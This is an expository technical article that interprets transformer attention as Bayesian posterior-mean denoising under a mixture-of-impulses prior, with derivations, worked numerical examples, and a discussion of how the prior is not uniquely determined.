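# Reading Attention as Bayesian Denoising over Mixtures of Impulse Distributions

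## Attention, Gaussian noise and mixtures of impulses

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. It represents a text as a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. To compute a new vector, an attention layer compares a query with every vector in the list, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and returns a weighted average. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the transformer around this operation. The paper justified the formula on practical grounds, mainly speed and stable training, and offered no statistical model for it.

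Five years later, Henderson and Fehr (2022), in *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, showed that the same formula solves a problem in Bayesian statistics. Suppose someone draws a vector at random from a known list and passes it on with random noise added. The best guess at the original vector is a weighted average of the vectors in the list, and under the right assumptions the weights are exactly those of attention. The list represents prior knowledge, the query is the noisy observation, and the output of attention is the estimate of the original vector.

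### Attention for a single query

The vectors that an attention layer reads from are its context vectors, $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The layer also receives an input vector, for which it has to compute an output. Three matrices, whose entries the network learns in training, prepare these vectors for comparison. $W^Q$ turns the input vector into a query $q$, $W^K$ turns each context vector into a key $k_i$, and $W^V$ turns each context vector into a value $z_i W^V$. Query and keys have the same number of coordinates, the key dimension $d$. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$ to get a score:

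$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Henderson and Fehr compute the same score differently. They use both $W^Q$ and $W^K$ to project the query into the space of the context vectors, then take the dot product of the projected query $u$ with $z_i$.

The softmax function turns scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and the layer then averages the values with the resulting weights:

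$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, z_i W^V$$

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Two scores one unit apart get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Two scores eight units apart get 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the weighted average is almost a copy of one value.

That sensitivity is why attention divides the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$. If the coordinates of query and key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. In the original transformer each key had 64 coordinates, so unscaled dot products would typically have differed by about 8 or more. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values make the softmax's gradients, which training depends on, extremely small. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance of the scores back to 1. In the Bayesian reading,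 $\sqrt{d}$ is also the variance of the noise, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

The query and the context vectors come from the same sequence in self-attention and from different sequences in cross-attention, as when a decoder generating a translation uses the vectors an encoder made from the source sentence. A head is one copy of the mechanism with its own three matrices, and a layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original model) and joins their outputs. Henderson and Fehr start from the simplest case, one head of cross-attention with one query.

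### A vector seen through Gaussian noise

Let $v$ be a true vector with $p$ coordinates that an observer cannot see directly. The observer sees $u = v + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent Gaussian error to every coordinate, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For a given $v$, the probability density of the observation is

$$g(u; v, \sigma^2 I) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{p/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

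The density falls as the squared distance between $u$ and $v$ grows. Swapping $u$ and $v$ does not change the density, and Henderson and Fehr use this symmetry.

The observer also has a prior, a distribution $f(v)$ that describes the true vector before the observation arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and density and rescales the product so that the total probability is one:

$$p(v \mid u) = \frac{f(v)\, g(u; v, \sigma^2 I)}{\int f(v')\, g(u; v', \sigma^2 I)\, dv'}$$

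The result is the posterior, which describes the true vector after the observation.

A posterior is a whole distribution, whereas a denoiser has to return one vector. It could return the most probable one. It could also return the posterior mean $m$, the average of $v$ under the posterior, and this is the better choice for anyone who wants a small squared error. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, prove it by writing out the expected squared error and setting its derivative to zero. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives a proof that also puts a price on every other choice. For any guess $a$, write $v - a$ as $(v - m) + (m - a)$ and expand the square. The cross term vanishes, because $v - m$ averages to zero under the posterior, and what remains is

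$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|v - a\|^2 \mid u\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\|v - m\|^2 \mid u\right] + \|m - a\|^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when $a = m$. The argument assumes finite variances and squared-error loss, but not Gaussian noise or a particular prior. An observer who only wanted to name the exact vector as often as possible would pick the most probable one instead.

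### Impulses, mixtures and a worked example

An impulse distribution, also called a point mass or Dirac delta, has all its mass at one point. An impulse at $z$ is written $\delta_z$, and a draw from it always gives $z$. A mixture distribution is a weighted sum of simpler distributions, called its components, with nonnegative weights $\pi_i$ that add up to one. To draw from a mixture, one picks component $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and then draws from that component. A mixture of impulses, $\sum_i \pi_i \delta_{z_i}$, is therefore a list of possible vectors with a probability attached to each.

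With such a prior the integrals in Bayes' rule collapse into sums, since an impulse contributes only at its own point. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives the result, which is again a mixture of impulses at the same points with new weights:

$$w_i \propto \pi_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|u - z_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i$$

Take a single number that is either 0 or 4, each with probability one half. An instrument adds Gaussian noise with variance 4 and shows 3. The squared distances from 3 to the two candidates are 9 and 1. Dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 8$ gives exponents of $-1.125$ and $-0.125$, hence likelihood factors of 0.325 and 0.882. The equal prior weights cancel. After rescaling, the probability of 0 is 0.269 and that of 4 is 0.731, so the posterior mean is

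$$0.269 \times 0 + 0.731 \times 4 \approx 2.92$$

The weights are again 0.73 and 0.27 because the two exponents differ by one, and a softmax gives these weights to any two scores one unit apart. Bayes' rule over a finite list with Gaussian noise always gives softmax weights. The remaining question is whether the exponents, which contain squared distances, can match the dot products of attention.

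The answer 2.92 is the best guess by squared error, with an expected loss of 3.15, even though the true number can never be 2.92. Guessing 4 would be exactly right 73 per cent of the time but would lose 4.30 on average, because squared error penalises its misses heavily. Milanfar and Delbracio describe the same effect in image processing, where averaging over all plausible clean images produces a blurred one.

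The estimate depends on both the noise variance and the prior. If the variance drops to 1, the weight on 4 rises to 0.98 and the estimate to 3.93. If it rises to 100, the observation of 3 carries almost no information and the estimate falls to 2.04, close to the prior average of 2. The prior can also outweigh the observation. With the original noise variance but a prior probability of 0.9 for the value 0, the estimate is 0.93, even though 3 is much closer to 4 than to 0.

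In each of these cases, the observation affects only the weights, and the values being averaged are always 0 and 4. Attention has the same structure, since the query determines how much each context vector counts but is not itself included in the average. A denoiser has this structure only when the components are impulses. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) explains that when the components are Gaussians with some width, a good denoiser has to infer which component produced the observation and also shrink the observation towards that component's centre, so the output retains part of the observation.

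### Where the reading came from

The idea began when Henderson (2020) asked, in *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning*, what allows attention-based models to apply what they have learned to texts of any length. He observed that a transformer represents a text as a bag of vectors. The number of vectors grows with the text, and reordering them changes nothing because the vectors themselves encode word order. Bayesian nonparametrics deals with objects of this sort, distributions that no fixed number of parameters can describe, and Henderson proposed using it to analyse how transformers generalise.

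He also gave an example that contains much of the later algebra. It treats the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as a forecast of the queries in a later attention layer. Each vector is the center of a Gaussian with variance 1 and weight proportional to $\exp(\frac{1}{2}\|x_i\|^2)$. Given a query $q$, the posterior probability of component $i$ is proportional to $\exp(q \cdot x_i)$, which gives the attention weight without the scaling. Henderson offered this as one possibility, without committing to a particular distribution. The example does not interpret the average that attention computes with these weights.

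The August 2022 preprint supplied that part for an engineering purpose. Henderson and Fehr, both at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, wanted to build a variational autoencoder for transformers, a network that squeezes its input through a deliberately noisy internal code and learns to reconstruct the input from it. Such a network needs probability distributions over its codes. Existing methods provided them for a single vector of fixed length, but a transformer's code is a set of vectors that varies in size. Henderson and Fehr solved this problem by treating the set as a mixture distribution. This led to the nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB), a method that adds learned uncertainty to the context vectors and limits the information they carry. The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 as *A VAE for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational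 Information Bottleneck*. According to Fehr's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2025), which grew out of the project, Henderson did the theoretical derivations, and Fehr did the implementation and designed the experiments.

Henderson and Fehr name as their inspiration a result that Christopher Bishop presented in 1995: if each of several classes produces normally distributed data with equal spread, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities as a softmax. They moved the Gaussian from the classes to the observation, which the symmetry of the density permits, and so brought the averaging of vectors into the Bayesian account. They believed this interpretation was novel. Chedid, however, credits the Gaussian model of the attention weights, including a prior that depends on the lengths of the keys, to Gabbur and colleagues, and *Manifold Projection and Iterative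 Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes the denoising view as "not a new observation". That seems fair for the weights alone, since Henderson's own example of 2020 also has the length-dependent prior. The more distinctive contribution of 2022 is denoising attention, a generalised operation that returns the posterior mean under any prior distribution. Ordinary attention is the special case in which the prior is made up of impulses.

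### Three claims under one name

"Attention is Bayesian denoising" can mean three things, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The Bayesian reading of attention can be taken as an algebraic identity: for any context vectors and any projected query, the weighted average that attention computes equals the posterior mean under a certain mixture of impulses and a certain noise variance. This identity can be proved without data and holds even for a network whose matrices are still random, so it cannot by itself show what training has achieved. Henderson and Fehr need only one construction that works, and they allow that others might serve equally well.

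The phrase can also mean that queries in a trained network behave like noisy versions of something the context vectors describe, and that the layer's output comes close to the best available estimate of it. That estimate is the Bayes-optimal denoiser's output, the posterior mean under the distribution that generated the data. A layer can satisfy the identity exactly and still be far from this estimate, because its output can be the posterior mean for the wrong prior. Suppose that in the example above the true number is 0 nine times out of ten, but the denoiser assumes even odds. It returns 2.92 where 0.93 would be best, and its expected squared error is 6.84 instead of 2.85. Attention faces a real risk of this kind of error. According to *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, the optimal weights for a mixture of Gaussians contain a separate offset for each component, which standard dot-product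 attention cannot encode. Experiments are needed to determine whether training overcomes such limits.

The most ambitious version holds that transformers generalise well to new inputs because their representations work as distributions of this kind. Henderson's 2020 paper started from this hope, and Fehr writes that experiments with NVIB offer "a principled Bayesian explanation of how pretrained Transformers encode and generalise information". Chedid is more cautious. He gives exact conditions under which attention weights are posterior probabilities and attention outputs are posterior means, and leaves the link to generalisation as an open problem. One obstacle is that the identity concerns the squared error of an estimated vector, whereas a language model has to predict the next word. An output of 2.92 is the same whether the true value is certain to be 2.92 or could be either 0 or 4. If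 the next word depends on that difference, the estimate that minimises squared error omits information needed for the prediction.

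## Writing one attention head as a denoiser

The proof that attention computes a posterior mean needs only one regrouping of matrices and one completed square. Henderson and Fehr give the proof, and Fehr's thesis includes every line. Care is needed mostly in keeping track of which vector is the observation and which factor belongs to the prior.

### Moving the query into the space of the context vectors

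A denoiser measures how far each candidate lies from the observation, so both must lie in the same space. Attention in its usual form does not meet this condition, because it compares the query with keys, which have $d$ coordinates, while the context vectors have $p$. It then averages values, which differ from both the keys and the context vectors.

Regrouping the matrices removes the mismatch. Let $u'$ be the layer's input vector, written as a row. The dot product of query and key is then

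$$q \cdot k_i = (u' W^Q)(z_i W^K)^\top = u' W^Q (W^K)^\top z_i^\top = u \cdot z_i, \qquad u = u' W^Q (W^K)^\top$$

The projected query $u$ has $p$ coordinates, like the context vectors. The key dimension $d$ survives only in the scaling factor $\sqrt{d}$.

The value matrix comes out of the sum, because averaging vectors and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first:

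$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, z_i W^V = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, z_i\right) W^V = \mathrm{Attn}(u, Z)\, W^V$$

$\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z)$ is the weighted average of the context vectors themselves. This is the function that Henderson and Fehr interpret as a denoiser.

Many transformers also add a learned bias vector to each query, key and value. Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, show that the construction still works with these biases. The query bias becomes part of $u$. The key bias adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output. The value bias can be added to the output at the end, since the attention weights sum to one.

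### Completing the square

The score is now $u \cdot z_i / \sqrt{d}$, a dot product, whereas a Gaussian density contains a squared distance. Expanding the square connects the two: $\|u - z_i\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|z_i\|^2 - 2\, u \cdot z_i$. Solving for the dot product and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives

$$\frac{u \cdot z_i}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}} - \frac{\|u - z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

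The softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product. The factor $\exp(\|u\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d})$ is the same for every context vector, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total. What remains is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\pi_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|u - z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|u - z_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{\|z_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)}$$

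This is Bayes' rule for a mixture of impulses. The prior is $F_Z = \sum_i \pi_i \delta_{z_i}$, with one impulse at each context vector. The noise variance is $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$, because a Gaussian likelihood has $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator of its exponent and attention has $2\sqrt{d}$ there. The attention weights are the posterior probabilities of the context vectors, and $\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z)$ is the posterior mean.

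The prior weights depend on the context vectors and on $d$, but not on the query, so the same prior applies to every query. If the prior could change with the query, the Bayesian reading would be trivial, because one could match any set of attention weights by choosing a new prior for each query.

The prior gives longer vectors more weight. With a key dimension of 64, the noise variance is 8, and a context vector whose squared length exceeds another's by 16 has about 2.7 times the prior probability. If all the context vectors have the same length, every prior weight is $1/n$. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) states that softmax weights match weights based purely on Gaussian distance under this equal-length condition. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* derives attention from a uniform prior, so it has to assume that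 the keys have roughly equal length. Henderson and Fehr account for differences in length in the prior, so their result is exact without that assumption, though other priors can give the same output.

*DiScoFormer* (2025), which uses transformers to estimate probability densities, completes the same square but leaves the matrix between the two vectors in place, calls it $B$, and measures squared length as $\|x\|_B^2 = x B x^\top$. Attention then becomes Gaussian smoothing with extra weights $\exp(\frac{1}{2}\|x_j\|_B^2)$. This works only if $B$ is symmetric and gives no vector a negative squared length. A transformer learns $W^Q$ and $W^K$ separately, and nothing in ordinary training makes $W^Q (W^K)^\top$ symmetric. Folding the matrices into $u$ avoids the restriction, but the noisy observation is then a vector the layer has built with its own trained matrices rather than the input it received.

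### Denoising attention for any distribution

So far the posterior mean is a finite sum. Henderson and Fehr turn it back into an integral, reversing the step by which impulses reduce the integrals in Bayes' rule to sums. If $f_Z$ denotes the density of $F_Z$ and $g$ the Gaussian density of the noise, then

$$\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z) = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i \, g(u; z_i, \sqrt{d}\, I)\, z_i}{\sum_j \pi_j \, g(u; z_j, \sqrt{d}\, I)} = \frac{\int f_Z(v)\, g(u; v, \sqrt{d}\, I)\, v \, dv}{\int f_Z(v)\, g(u; v, \sqrt{d}\, I)\, dv}$$

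Nothing on the right-hand side requires the prior to consist of impulses. Replacing $f_Z$ by the density $f$ of an arbitrary distribution $F$ gives denoising attention:

$$\mathrm{DAttn}(u; F) = \frac{\int f(v)\, g(u; v, \sqrt{d}\, I)\, v \, dv}{\int f(v)\, g(u; v, \sqrt{d}\, I)\, dv}$$

In this notation the identity reads $\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z) = \mathrm{DAttn}(u; F_Z)$.

Strictly speaking, an impulse has no density. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* writes the same posterior mean by integrating directly against the probability distribution $F$, so one formula covers both impulses and smooth distributions. It is defined for every $F$ and every $u$, because the Gaussian factor falls off fast enough to keep both integrals finite even if $F$ spreads its mass very far out. Henderson and Fehr give the normalising constant of $g$ as $1/\sqrt{2\pi\sqrt{d}}$, which is correct for a single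 coordinate but should be raised to the power $p$ for $p$ coordinates. This error doesn't affect the posterior mean, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator.

If $F$ is a mixture of impulses with weights other than those of $F_Z$, denoising attention needs only a small change to the usual formula. Fehr derives it for practical use:

$$\mathrm{DAttn}(u; F) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{u \cdot z_i}{\sqrt{d}} + \log \pi_i - \frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right) z_i$$

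Each context vector's score includes an extra term, which combines the vector's log prior weight with a penalty for its length. Under the prior of ordinary attention, this term is the same for every context vector, so the standard formula can omit it.

A smooth prior takes denoising attention beyond anything that ordinary attention can do with a finite list. Let $F$ be a Gaussian centred at zero with variance $s^2$ per coordinate. The posterior mean is then

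$$\mathrm{DAttn}(u; F) = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sqrt{d}}\, u$$

For $d = 4$ and $s^2 = 2$, the output is half the query, however long the query is. Ordinary attention over finitely many context vectors always returns a point in their convex hull, which is bounded, so no finite list reproduces this function for all queries. Henderson and Fehr accordingly do not claim the converse, that ordinary attention can reproduce every case of denoising attention.

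A second way to extend attention to arbitrary distributions is easy to confuse with this one. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* keeps the exponential of the dot product and averages over a distribution $\mu$ of context vectors, which corresponds to an infinite list of vectors drawn from $\mu$. For the centred Gaussian, with the same scaling, that formula gives $(s^2/\sqrt{d})\, u$. At $d = 4$ and $s^2 = 4$ the output is twice the query, while denoising attention with the Gaussian as its prior returns two thirds of it. The outputs differ because of the length-dependent weights, which make dot-product attention over $\mu$ correspond to a prior that gives long vectors more weight than $\mu$ does. When $\mu$ is this wide, the extra weight grows so fast with length that the total is infinite, and no such prior exists. This problem cannot arise with finitely many context vectors.

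### Two context vectors worked through

Take a key dimension of 4, so that the noise variance is 2, and let the context vectors have four coordinates as well:

$$z_1 = (2, 0, 0, 0), \qquad z_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), \qquad u = (1, 1, 0, 0)$$

Ordinary attention computes the dot products 2 and 1, divides them by 2, and applies the softmax to the scores 1 and 0.5. The weights are 0.622 and 0.378. The Bayesian calculation reaches them by a longer route, with $2\sqrt{d} = 4$ in every exponent:

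| Quantity | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 4 | 1 |
| Prior weight | 0.679 | 0.321 |
| Squared distance from $u$ | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood factor | 0.607 | 0.779 |
| Prior weight times likelihood factor | 0.412 | 0.250 |
| Posterior probability | 0.622 | 0.378 |

Both routes lead to the same average:

$$0.622 \times (2, 0, 0, 0) + 0.378 \times (0, 1, 0, 0) \approx (1.245,\ 0.378,\ 0,\ 0)$$

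The query is closer to $z_2$, but $z_1$ gets the larger weight. The likelihood favours $z_2$ by a factor of about 1.28, while the prior favours $z_1$ by a factor of about 2.12 because $z_1$ is twice as long. With equal priors, the denoiser would give $z_1$ and $z_2$ weights of 0.438 and 0.562 and return $(0.876, 0.562, 0, 0)$. Attention therefore does not always give the most weight to the context vector closest to the query.

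In this example, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the first two coordinates of the query. The vector $z_1$ gets the larger attention weight whenever $2u_1 - u_2$ is positive, but it is the nearer vector only when $2u_1 - u_2$ exceeds 1.5. Between 0 and 1.5, the longer vector $z_1$ therefore gets more weight even though the shorter one is closer. This happens for the query $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, where $2u_1 - u_2 = 1$.

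When the query is zero, all scores are zero, so attention weights the two vectors equally and returns their average, $(1, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The prior weights are 0.679 and 0.321, but in the Bayesian reading a zero query is still an observation that carries information. It lies closer to the short vector, $z_2$, and this evidence for $z_2$ exactly cancels the larger prior weight of $z_1$. The posterior equals the prior only when the query is equally far from both vectors.

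The prior also depends on where the origin is. Adding $(0, 3, 0, 0)$ to the query and both context vectors leaves all distances unchanged but makes $z_2$ the longer vector. The scores become 7 and 8, and the attention weights switch to 0.269 and 0.731. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* states more generally that such a shift changes softmax attention weights but not weights based on Gaussian distance. In the Bayesian reading, the shift leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the change in weights comes entirely from the prior.

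### What the identity covers

The identity holds for every query and every finite set of context vectors. The vectors can have any lengths and any number of coordinates, and if the same vector occurs twice, its prior weights add up. The proof makes no assumption about how the network produced $u$, and in many heads $u$ cannot be a context vector plus the assumed noise. When the context vectors have more coordinates than the keys, every projected query lies in a subspace with at most $d$ dimensions, because it has passed through $(W^K)^\top$. Independent noise in all $p$ coordinates would almost always push an observation out of that subspace. The formula still gives the right weights because it can be evaluated at any $u$, but treating $u$ as a corrupted context vector then describes the calculation rather than the query's origin.

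In the denoising formula, $\sqrt{d}$ is the variance of the noise in each coordinate, so the standard deviation is $d^{1/4}$. For a key dimension of 64, the standard deviation is about 2.8, not 8. *Skyformer* (2021), which rewrites the softmax in terms of a Gaussian kernel, accordingly gives the kernel's bandwidth as the fourth root of the key dimension. It is easy to mistake $\sqrt{d}$ for the noise's standard deviation because, in the usual argument for the scaling factor, $\sqrt{d}$ is the standard deviation of the dot product of a random query and key. Using it as the noise's standard deviation throughout would divide the dot products by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, which would flatten the weights in the two-vector example to 0.562 and 0.438.

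The value matrix $W^V$ acts after the denoising. The head's output is the estimate of the true vector, $\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z)$, multiplied by $W^V$. If $W^V$ reverses the sign of every coordinate in the example, the head returns $(-1.245, -0.378, 0, 0)$, which points away from the query and would make no sense as a cleaned-up version of it. The denoising step is unchanged, and the posterior probabilities are still 0.622 and 0.378. Any test of whether a trained head moves its query towards a plausible true vector must therefore use the average before $W^V$ transforms it.

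## Checking whether the Bayesian reading is forced

The identity shows that one prior and one noise variance reproduce attention, but others do too, as Henderson and Fehr concede in a footnote. One construction is enough to generalise the formula, but the formula alone does not establish that long context vectors are more probable than short ones or that queries carry noise of variance $\sqrt{d}$.

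### One set of weights, many priors

Take any number $\lambda > 0$. Let the observation be $u/\lambda$ instead of $u$, let the noise variance be $\sqrt{d}/\lambda$, and let the prior weights be proportional to $\exp(\lambda \|z_i\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d})$. The prior weight times the likelihood is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\lambda\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\|u/\lambda - z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\lambda\sqrt{d}}\right) \exp\left(\frac{u \cdot z_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

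The first factor on the right is the same for every context vector, so it cancels and leaves the attention weight for any value of $\lambda$. Henderson and Fehr's construction is the case $\lambda = 1$.

The two-vector example had $d = 4$, $z_1 = (2,0,0,0)$, $z_2 = (0,1,0,0)$ and $u = (1,1,0,0)$, and attention gave weights of 0.622 and 0.378. With $\lambda = 2$ the observation is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ and the noise variance is 1. The prior weights become 0.818 and 0.182. The squared distances from the observation are 2.5 and 0.5, so the likelihood factors are 0.287 and 0.779. Multiplying the prior weights by these factors and rescaling gives 0.622 and 0.378 again.

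A small $\lambda$ makes the prior almost uniform, but it also places the observation far from the origin and makes the noise variance very large. A large $\lambda$ puts nearly all the prior weight on the longest vector and moves the observation towards the origin.

The observation can also be $u + c$ for some fixed vector $c$, with $\lambda = 1$ as before. The same algebra gives prior weights proportional to $\exp(\|z_i - c\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d})$, which are now larger for vectors farther from $c$ rather than from the origin. If some point is equally far from all the context vectors, choosing it as $c$ makes the prior uniform. Such a point always exists when there are at most $p + 1$ context vectors in general position. In the example, $(0.75, 0, 0, 0)$ is at distance 1.25 from both vectors. This choice requires assuming that every query misses its true vector by the same known offset, as well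 as by random noise.

Nor does the noise have to be Gaussian. Consider any noise model in which the probability of observing $u$ when the true vector is $z$ has the form

$$p(u \mid z) = h(u) \exp\left(\frac{u \cdot z}{\sqrt{d}} - A(z)\right)$$

Here $h$ does not depend on $z$, and $A(z)$ normalizes the distribution for each $z$. Prior weights proportional to $\exp(A(z_i))$ cancel $A$, and $h(u)$ is the same for all context vectors, so the posterior probabilities are again the attention weights. Gaussian noise of variance $\sqrt{d}$ is the case $A(z) = \|z\|^2 / (2\sqrt{d})$.

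A very different case has queries whose coordinates can only be $-1$, 0 or 1, with $h$ equal for all combinations. The factor $\exp(A(z))$ is then the product of $(1 + 2\cosh(z_k/\sqrt{d}))/3$ over the coordinates $k$. A context vector in this model is not a clean version of the query at all. It only sets the odds of the three values in each coordinate. The model still reproduces attention for every query it can generate, including the one in the example:

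| Model | Observation | Prior weights | Likelihood of $z_1$ relative to $z_2$ | Posterior probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 2 | $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | 0.679, 0.321 | 0.78 | 0.622, 0.378 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$ | 0.818, 0.182 | 0.37 | 0.622, 0.378 |
| Gaussian, variance 2, with offset | $(1.75, 1, 0, 0)$ | 0.500, 0.500 | 1.65 | 0.622, 0.378 |
| Three-valued coordinates | $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | 0.557, 0.443 | 1.31 | 0.622, 0.378 |

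In each row, the ratio of the prior weights times the ratio of the likelihoods is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, because the two scores differ by 0.5. Attention determines only this product, so whether the query is evidence for $z_1$ or for $z_2$ depends on how one splits the product between prior and likelihood.

The models predict different distributions of queries. For a given $\lambda$, the projected queries should scatter around the points $\lambda z_i$ with variance $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ in each coordinate. The average attention weights should differ too, because posterior probabilities averaged over all the observations a model generates equal its prior. In the example, $z_1$ would get an average weight of 0.679 if the queries followed Henderson and Fehr's model, and 0.818 if they followed the model with $\lambda = 2$. Choosing between these models therefore depends on how the queries are distributed,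 since the output for a given query cannot distinguish them.

Even a complete record of the queries may not determine the noise variance. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* gives an example in which the observations follow a centred Gaussian with variance $v$ per coordinate. Any noise variance $\sigma^2$ between 0 and $v$ is compatible with them, because a Gaussian prior with variance $v - \sigma^2$ accounts for the rest. Restricting the prior to a finite list of impulses removes this ambiguity, since the spread of the observations around each impulse then gives the noise variance, but that restriction is itself an assumption about the data.

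### The preference for long vectors

Henderson and Fehr's version has the advantage of using the projected query itself as the observation, without an offset or rescaling, but its prior is odd.

The prior weight of a context vector grows exponentially with its squared length. In GPT-3, which Chedid cites, vectors have 12,288 coordinates and keys have 128. If the coordinates are typically of size 1, a squared length is about 12,288, and two context vectors whose squared lengths differ by one per cent have prior weights that differ by a factor of about 230. The likelihood contains the inverse factor, so the attention weights need not be lopsided. But a prior this sensitive to tiny differences in length is hard to interpret as a description of what anyone knew about the true vector.

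The prior also depends on the noise variance, because $\sqrt{d}$ sets both. A prior normally describes the true vector before anyone measures it, so it should not change with the precision of the measurement. Here, if one vector's squared length exceeds another's by 16, its prior weight is 2.7 times the other's when the key dimension is 64, but only 1.65 times when the dimension is 256.

This makes attention behave unlike an ordinary denoiser when the noise is very small or very large. Suppose the ordinary denoiser has fixed, positive prior weights. As the noise variance falls to zero, the likelihood outweighs the prior and the denoiser returns the context vector nearest to the observation. Attention returns the vector with the largest dot product as its scores grow, which in the example is $z_1$, although $z_2$ is nearer. When the noise is very large, the denoiser returns the prior mean,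 whereas attention returns the unweighted average of the context vectors because its prior becomes uniform as the noise grows.

If both vectors in the example were equally common and the noise had variance 2, the correct weight on $z_1$ would be 0.438 instead of 0.622. Attention's estimate for this query would then have an expected squared error of 1.40, compared with 1.23 for the best estimate.

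Other derivations that start from Gaussian mixtures need the same correction. *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (Gabbur et al., 2021) uses a mixture in which each component generates both a query and a value, and recovers standard attention by tying each component's prior to the lengths of its key and value. *Identifying Stochastic Dynamics from Non-Sequential Data (DyNoSeD)* (2025) reaches the factor $\exp(\frac{1}{2}\|z_i\|^2)$ by matching a Gaussian mixture to the energy function of a memory network. In all these cases the factor serves to turn squared distances into dot products. None of the derivations gets it from data in which long vectors are more common.

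### What normalisation layers change

When all the context vectors have the same length, the prior is uniform. This is also the natural prior when the context vectors are independent draws from an unknown distribution, since each draw then counts once. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, prove a result for this case. They assume that the true vectors lie on a sphere centred at the origin and that the query is one such vector plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Softmax attention with scores $u \cdot z_i / \sigma^2$ then converges to the Bayes-optimal denoiser as the number of context vectors grows. (Their training experiments belong to a later section.)

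Real transformers come close to this condition because they normalise their vectors. RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so its squared length becomes $p$. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Smart and colleagues note that in many practical transformers the attention inputs therefore lie on a sphere "up to learned diagonal multipliers".

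The gains can make Henderson and Fehr's prior non-uniform. With two coordinates, for example, the normalised vectors $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \sqrt{2})$ both have squared length 2, but gains of 1.5 and 0.5 change their squared lengths to 4.5 and 0.5.

One can get the uniform prior back by choosing a different space. Let $n_i$ be the normalised vector before the gains, and let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of gains, so that $z_i = n_i \Gamma$. Then

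$$u \cdot z_i = (u\Gamma) \cdot n_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i z_i W^V = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i n_i\right) \Gamma W^V$$

The gains have moved into the projected query and the value matrix, just as $W^Q$ and $W^K$ moved into $u$. The vectors $n_i$ all have the same length, apart from the effect of a small constant added to avoid division by zero. In this space, attention can be read as a denoiser with a uniform prior, and its weights depend only on the distances between $u\Gamma$ and the $n_i$. The odd prior therefore depends partly on where one places the impulses. The change of space also changes the assumed noise, because noise that is equally strong in every direction before the gains are applied is stronger afterwards in coordinates with large gains.

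Query-key normalisation instead rescales the queries and keys after $W^Q$ and $W^K$ have produced them. *Test-time regression* (2025), which derives several kinds of sequence model from regression problems, notes that builders of large transformers use it to stabilise training. When queries and keys all have length 1, each score equals a negative squared distance in key space plus a constant, so the prior over keys is exactly uniform.

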